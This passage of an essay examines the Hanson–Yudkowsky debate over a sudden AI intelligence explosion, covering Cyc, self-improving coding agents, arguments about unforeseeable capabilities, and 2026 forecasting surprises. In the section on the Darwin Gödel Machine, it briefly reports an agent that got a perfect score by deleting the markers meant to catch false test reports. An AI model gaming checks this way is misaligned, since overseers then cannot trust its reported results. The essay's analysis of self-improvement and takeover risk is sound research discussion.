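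Hanson complained in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that it ignored Lenat's explanation. Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his earlier posts, so Hanson defended Lenat in a post called *I Heart CYC*. Hanson took the lesson of EURISKO to be that architecture, the basic design of an AI system, is overrated, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best self-improving AI ever should take that lesson seriously. Hanson admitted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But he concluded that if architecture is overrated, it is less plausible that a better one would set off a FOOM.

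Yudkowsky answered that a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A trainer could only teach it to hold up the right signs in the right order. He thought entering facts into a computer did not enable it to understand them. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Another reader pointed out that Google had already collected the text of the internet and had shown little interest in Cyc.

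Hanson was wrong on this point. Language models acquired broad knowledge without Cyc, by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of ordinary text. Liu (2025) reports in *Obituary for Cyc* that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work and grew to about 30 million statements, without the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting. Stephen Wolfram (2023), who knew Lenat, never managed to use Cyc himself but calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*.

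Lenat was right that programs like EURISKO needed far more knowledge, but wrong about how they would get it. Yudkowsky was right that an AI needs a general way of acquiring knowledge for itself. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scores their predictions, argues that Hanson expected each skill to need its own engineering, which implied that deep learning could not work.

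Hanson's conclusion about FOOM holds up better than his defence of Cyc. Much of the progress in language models came from more text and computing power, which are expensive and take time to build up, rather than from a design that suddenly put one small team far ahead. But Lenat thought that once a system knows enough, what it learns helps it learn more. If he was right, capability could still rise suddenly when a system reaches that level of knowledge, even if no change in architecture has that effect.

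### Self-improvement with language models

A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so the changes it proposes can have a reason behind them, which EURISKO's mutations lacked. Some recent systems combine such a model with a loop much like Lenat's. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who works on them, told Der Spiegel (2026) that these "open-ended" algorithms work much as scientists do. They look for harder problems and learn from each one, while an ordinary algorithm only carries out its assigned task.

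Zhang, Hu, Lu, Clune and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving program in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They began with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent analyzed its own failures and rewrote its own code. The system tested the new version on programming problems and kept it if it still worked. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%.

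The gain seems to have compounded somewhat, since progress was smaller and tapered off sooner when the researchers kept the rewriting agent fixed at its original version. But the underlying language model never changed, so the loop improved only the tools and instructions around it. The system also produced a case similar to H59. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from reporting tests they had never run, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false reports.

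Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving the model itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes how Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. The system made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini was helping to train its own successors, but the gain was small and each cycle took months. If a 1% gain led to a further gain only 1% as large, and so on, as in Yudkowsky's compiler example, the total would level off at about 1.01%.

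AI's effect on research as a whole is harder to measure. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who reported using its model Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But in a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Both studies are now old by the standards of the field. The programmers in the trial did not work at AI laboratories, and their result does not show that the people at Anthropic were wrong, but it does mean that a survey is not enough to establish the size of a speed-up.

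If AI were already greatly accelerating AI research, capabilities should be rising faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2025 it found that the best score had been rising almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, so that training is a more likely cause than AI doing its own research.

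By September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, and a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the usual pace. A single jump of this size is too little evidence to show a steeper trend, though it might be the start of one.

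Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

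Lenat had similarly concluded in 1983 that automated discovery needs a way to carry out or simulate experiments, and he warned that a simulator limits what a program can find. Given a simulator built on Newton's physics, a program might rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. EURISKO used simulated battles, and the two recent systems used automatic tests of code. Much AI research can be tested this way, but choices about which questions are worth pursuing are harder to score.

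The argument about organisations is weaker inside an AI company. Hospitals and government offices may take years to change how they work, but an AI laboratory can use a better research tool at once and build its next model without waiting for them to change.

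## Can capabilities that nobody can foresee support a forecast?

Magic, the last item on Yudkowsky's list, takes up only a few paragraphs at the end of his post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Past ages failed to foresee what later ones would do. Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, and a very few might have suggested space travel or computers. Hardly any would have thought of nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of molecules. People also thought some feats impossible that others later achieved, such as turning lead into gold.
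2. Everyone involved was human, so the people who sprang these surprises were the same kind of mind as the people they surprised.
3. A gap between kinds of mind produces larger surprises. Yudkowsky's examples are what a gun is to a wolf and what genetic engineering is to natural selection.
4. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so a mind smarter than ours is likely to try to improve itself. It will look for shortcuts, and it may find some that we cannot see.
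5. We should therefore expect a significant chance of being surprised by how fast it improves.

Yudkowsky meant the surprise a Victorian would feel at nanotechnology itself, not the mild surprise of getting it 50% sooner than planned.

The steps give good support to the claim that a smarter mind's methods will surprise us. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. Of the two historical examples, nanotechnology is the better example of something that nobody had thought to ask about. Making gold was a familiar idea because alchemists had tried to do it for centuries, and people were wrong only about whether it could be done.

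Support for a surprising pace is weaker. The beginner can predict losing, but not how many moves it will take. The historical examples aren't about speed either. The Victorians would have been astonished by nanotechnology however long it took to develop. Yudkowsky can infer a surprising pace from strange methods only if self-improvement has shortcuts and the AI finds them early.

His remark about shortcuts does suggest a reason to expect surprises to make progress faster, because discovering another way to make an improvement can shorten the time needed but can't lengthen it. Suppose a forecaster knows three ways to make some improvement, which would take two, five and ten years, and so predicts two years. If the AI discovers a fourth way, it will use it if it takes one year and ignore it if it takes twenty.

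This works only if the forecaster is right about the known methods. If the two-year method runs into an obstacle and needs eight years, the AI will take five. Such forecasts also tend to underestimate the time needed, because the smallest of several uncertain estimates is often the most over-optimistic.

Yudkowsky described a case of this during the debate. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power and extended the trend in computers to predict when they would match it. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's calculations implied that AI would arrive by about 2008. Computers grew even larger than Moravec had expected, but the AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky has made a similar mistake. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer adds that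 someone with a record of false alarms can still be right.

Logic also limits how far a forecaster can expect to be surprised in a known direction, because a forecaster who is confident that progress will beat the forecast should change the forecast. The revised forecast can still have a wider spread of possible dates, perhaps with more weight on the early ones. Someone who gave a 10% chance to a huge gain within a month might raise it to 20% or 40% after reading about magic, but the five steps give no basis for choosing between those numbers.

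### Objections from readers

One reader of the original post accepted that the future often achieves what the past thought impossible, but considered this irrelevant because people are bad at predicting which impossible feats will happen. The reader added that crackpots everywhere use the same fact to defend their claims.

The complaint about crackpots applies more when someone uses past surprises to defend a specific claim, such as that a particular perpetual motion machine works. Yudkowsky used them to support a much vaguer claim, that something will surprise us, which is easier to defend. He loses that advantage if he uses the same history to predict a particular event such as FOOM.

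Another reader thought that the prophets of 1900 would have got some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington on the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion. Eddington thought a theory might survive a conflict with Maxwell's equations, or even with an experiment, but saw no hope for one that broke the second law, which has held. Yudkowsky had counted breaking "laws of physics" among the achievements of later civilisations, although he noted that people had been wrong to think they were laws.

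A week later, Yudkowsky wrote that physics probably limits what a finite computer can do and how much hardware anyone can assemble in a given time. He argued that this would not affect his prediction if the limits were very high compared with human brains. In that case, the second law would not prevent FOOM, since an AI could far surpass people without coming near the limit the law sets. But the law is still something definite that a forecaster can know about minds of any intelligence.

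A third commenter asked what evidence there was that insight could help anyone understand or create intelligence. If it could not, the commenter wrote, recursion would not be powerful and magic would never get started. This seems right, since a mind might be capable of astonishing things in physics or medicine and still improve its own intelligence only slowly.

### Hanson on thinking about distant things

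On 26 November 2008, the day after Yudkowsky's post, Hanson published *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*. It does not name Yudkowsky's post or discuss magic, so reading it as a reply is an interpretation. Hanson drew on an article in *Science* by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who reported that people think more abstractly about things that are hypothetical or distant in time, space or social connection.

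In one experiment they described, students were more confident that a study would confirm a theory if they expected the study to take place later. In another, people thinking about a guest lecture further in the future cared more about how interesting it was and less about whether the time was convenient. People also took greater risks in bets that were further off.

Hanson inferred that people who think about the distant future will be too confident, rely too heavily on theories and neglect what is feasible. He thought they were primed to expect a global conflict, predicted by some theory, with an alien and united enemy, and to overlook the possibility of trillions of quirky creatures, not so different from us, who mostly get along. He added that a bias towards a picture does not make it false.

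Magic fits part of this description. The argument is extremely abstract and concerns a mind very unlike our own. The charge of overconfidence fits less well, because the argument is that people should be less sure of what they can foresee. One of the psychologists' findings also counts against Hanson, whose own forecast extended a pattern in economic growth into the distant future. They found that people relied more on the overall trend, and less on local departures from it, when they thought about somewhere far away.

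Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was trying to find the truth by reversing a mistake. Suppose a bias leads people to believe a story with nine parts. Correcting for it does not show that all nine are false. If each part independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all nine were false would be about 0.2%, while the chance that at least one was false would be about 99.8%. Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson should say only that people neglect futures with at least one of the features on his list, such as quirky or peaceful beings.

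Hanson answered that the bias seems to make people keep adding matching elements to a story, however many it already has, though he acknowledged that the article had no data directly testing this. If he is right, we have reason to distrust a story in which every part fits the same mood. That still doesn't justify believing the opposite of every part, so Yudkowsky's correction holds.

### The demand for tested ideas

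Hanson generalized his objection on 3 December in *Test Near, Apply Far*. He wrote that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on nearby things they know well before applying them to distant, unfamiliar things. For example, someone who explains the great voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before it happened. Hanson replied that it was hard to know what evidence such observers would have had, and conceded that some of them might not have been able to predict it well. The concession matters because Yudkowsky regarded the origin of human minds as one of the closest precedents for advanced AI. But it shows only that tested ideas can fail. The observers would still have had no way to tell the right untested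 idea from the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson applied the rule consistently. Hanson had once modelled an economy with machine workers, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the model left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take on before it became untested. Hanson replied that simple models use a single quantity for labour, which covers both the number of workers and their speed. Yudkowsky thought number and speed were not interchangeable, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month.

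The next day, Hanson compared forecasts of FOOM to the "hockey-stick" business plans of the dot-com years, in which sales grow slowly and then shoot up. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand and finds that growth is either very slow or very fast in almost all of them. The company then argues that even a 0.1% chance of very fast growth makes it a superb investment. But very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models allow it. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist. Hanson agreed that explosive growth sometimes happens, but said that being able to model it is little evidence that it will happen.

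Hanson's *What Core Argument?* (10 December) comes closest to answering magic directly. He understood Yudkowsky's FOOM to last about a week, and guessed that it needed more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or about 66 doublings, one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He suggested some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth (7 to 20 doublings) before it had nanotechnology, and more growth after that. He also said that a FOOM lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument.

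Yudkowsky had written that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, pointing out that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, that evolution designed the brain haphazardly, and that most of the universe is far more extreme than the Earth. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that there were probably large improvements to find in the design of minds, but this does not show how easy it will be to find many of them quickly.

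Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has visible flaws. He thought that correcting just one of them, the time scientists lose to false leads, silly ideas and bathroom breaks, would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that being able to tell that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to build a car. A machine could easily provide a factor of about four by working 168 hours a week instead of 40. The remaining factor of about 240 would have to come from better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and someone would first have to work out how to build that.

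### Later versions of the dispute

Hanson still held this position in 2019. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* from that year, he thinks people are consistently overconfident in their estimates about things that are abstract and far away. He also said that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions of systems.

He also argued, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), that economics should still apply to AIs very different from people. Most economic theory describes imaginary agents who always make the best possible move, so it does not depend on human weaknesses. This is a serious alternative to magic, because it allows some predictions about a superior player without predicting its moves. However, a theory of how agents choose among their options does not list the options, and Yudkowsky expected the options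 to surprise us.

Hanson's 2008 point about an alien enemy has since become a complaint about "othering", or treating AIs as a hostile group because they are different. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith quotes Hanson calling this tendency his best single explanation of why people disagree about AI. Carlsmith agrees that worries about AI involve fear of an uncontrolled other, but asks whether such fear is always the bad kind of othering. Hanson returned to the subject in *Don't Other AIs*, posted on 25 September 2026. The complaint is about people's motives and doesn't settle how fast an AI could improve.

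The economist Roger Myerson shares something like Yudkowsky's premise but favors a method closer to Hanson's. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) expects that AI could change the world in ways that "defy our comprehension". He therefore recommends using general ideas from the social sciences and comparing AI with earlier technologies, while treating any resulting predictions as informed speculation.

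Yudkowsky's side has partly shifted from citing unimaginable feats to citing measured ones. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky helped to write, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Its main example is the game of Go. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

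This is better evidence about pace than the Victorian example, because it shows how long AI took to pass through the human range. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself and get each result immediately. Few other tasks give such quick and certain results, so the example shows that the human range can be narrow in one skill, but not that it is narrow for intelligence in general.

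Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell a story that developed on blogs and mailing lists mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI becomes incomprehensibly alien as it improves itself. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. Hanson made much the same complaint in 2008.

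### Two surprises of 2026

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and the "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, were the furthest off. Todd was more optimistic than most about AI's progress, yet he had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

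These errors do point towards faster progress, as Yudkowsky expected. But forecasters misjudged the size of something they were already watching, and he set that kind of surprise aside when he wrote about nanotechnology arriving 50% sooner. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes the repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness", a failure to see how quickly steady percentage growth compounds. If that is right, forecasters failed to follow a known trend, and better arithmetic could correct the error.

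The direction also varied. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes developments that changed people's expectations during the year. They include a breakthrough in mathematics and a surge in revenue, but also a jump in capabilities that then flattened out and AI's continuing struggles to run a business.

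A scorecard like Todd's could not have recorded a Victorian kind of surprise, because forecasters have to write down a question before anyone can score their answers, and nobody writes down a question about something they cannot imagine. The scorecard therefore shows that people misjudged the pace of AI over 18 months, but it doesn't measure how often something wholly unforeseen happens.

The other surprise came from mathematics. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof about multiplying large square tables of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows and n columns. Decades of human work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to fall eventually to 2. The AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and proved that no method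 can do better.

Leaving aside constant factors, which can matter a great deal in practice, the number of steps for n = 10,000 would be:

| Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3 (usual method) | 1,000 billion |
| 2.37 (best before the AI's result) | about 3 billion |
| 2.25 (proved to be the limit) | 1 billion |
| 2 (what many expected) | 100 million |

The new method is about three times faster than the old record at this size, but the limit is ten times slower than many had hoped. Researchers had been trying to find the exponent for decades, but they didn't expect this answer. An AI found a shortcut and also proved that no better one exists for the same problem.
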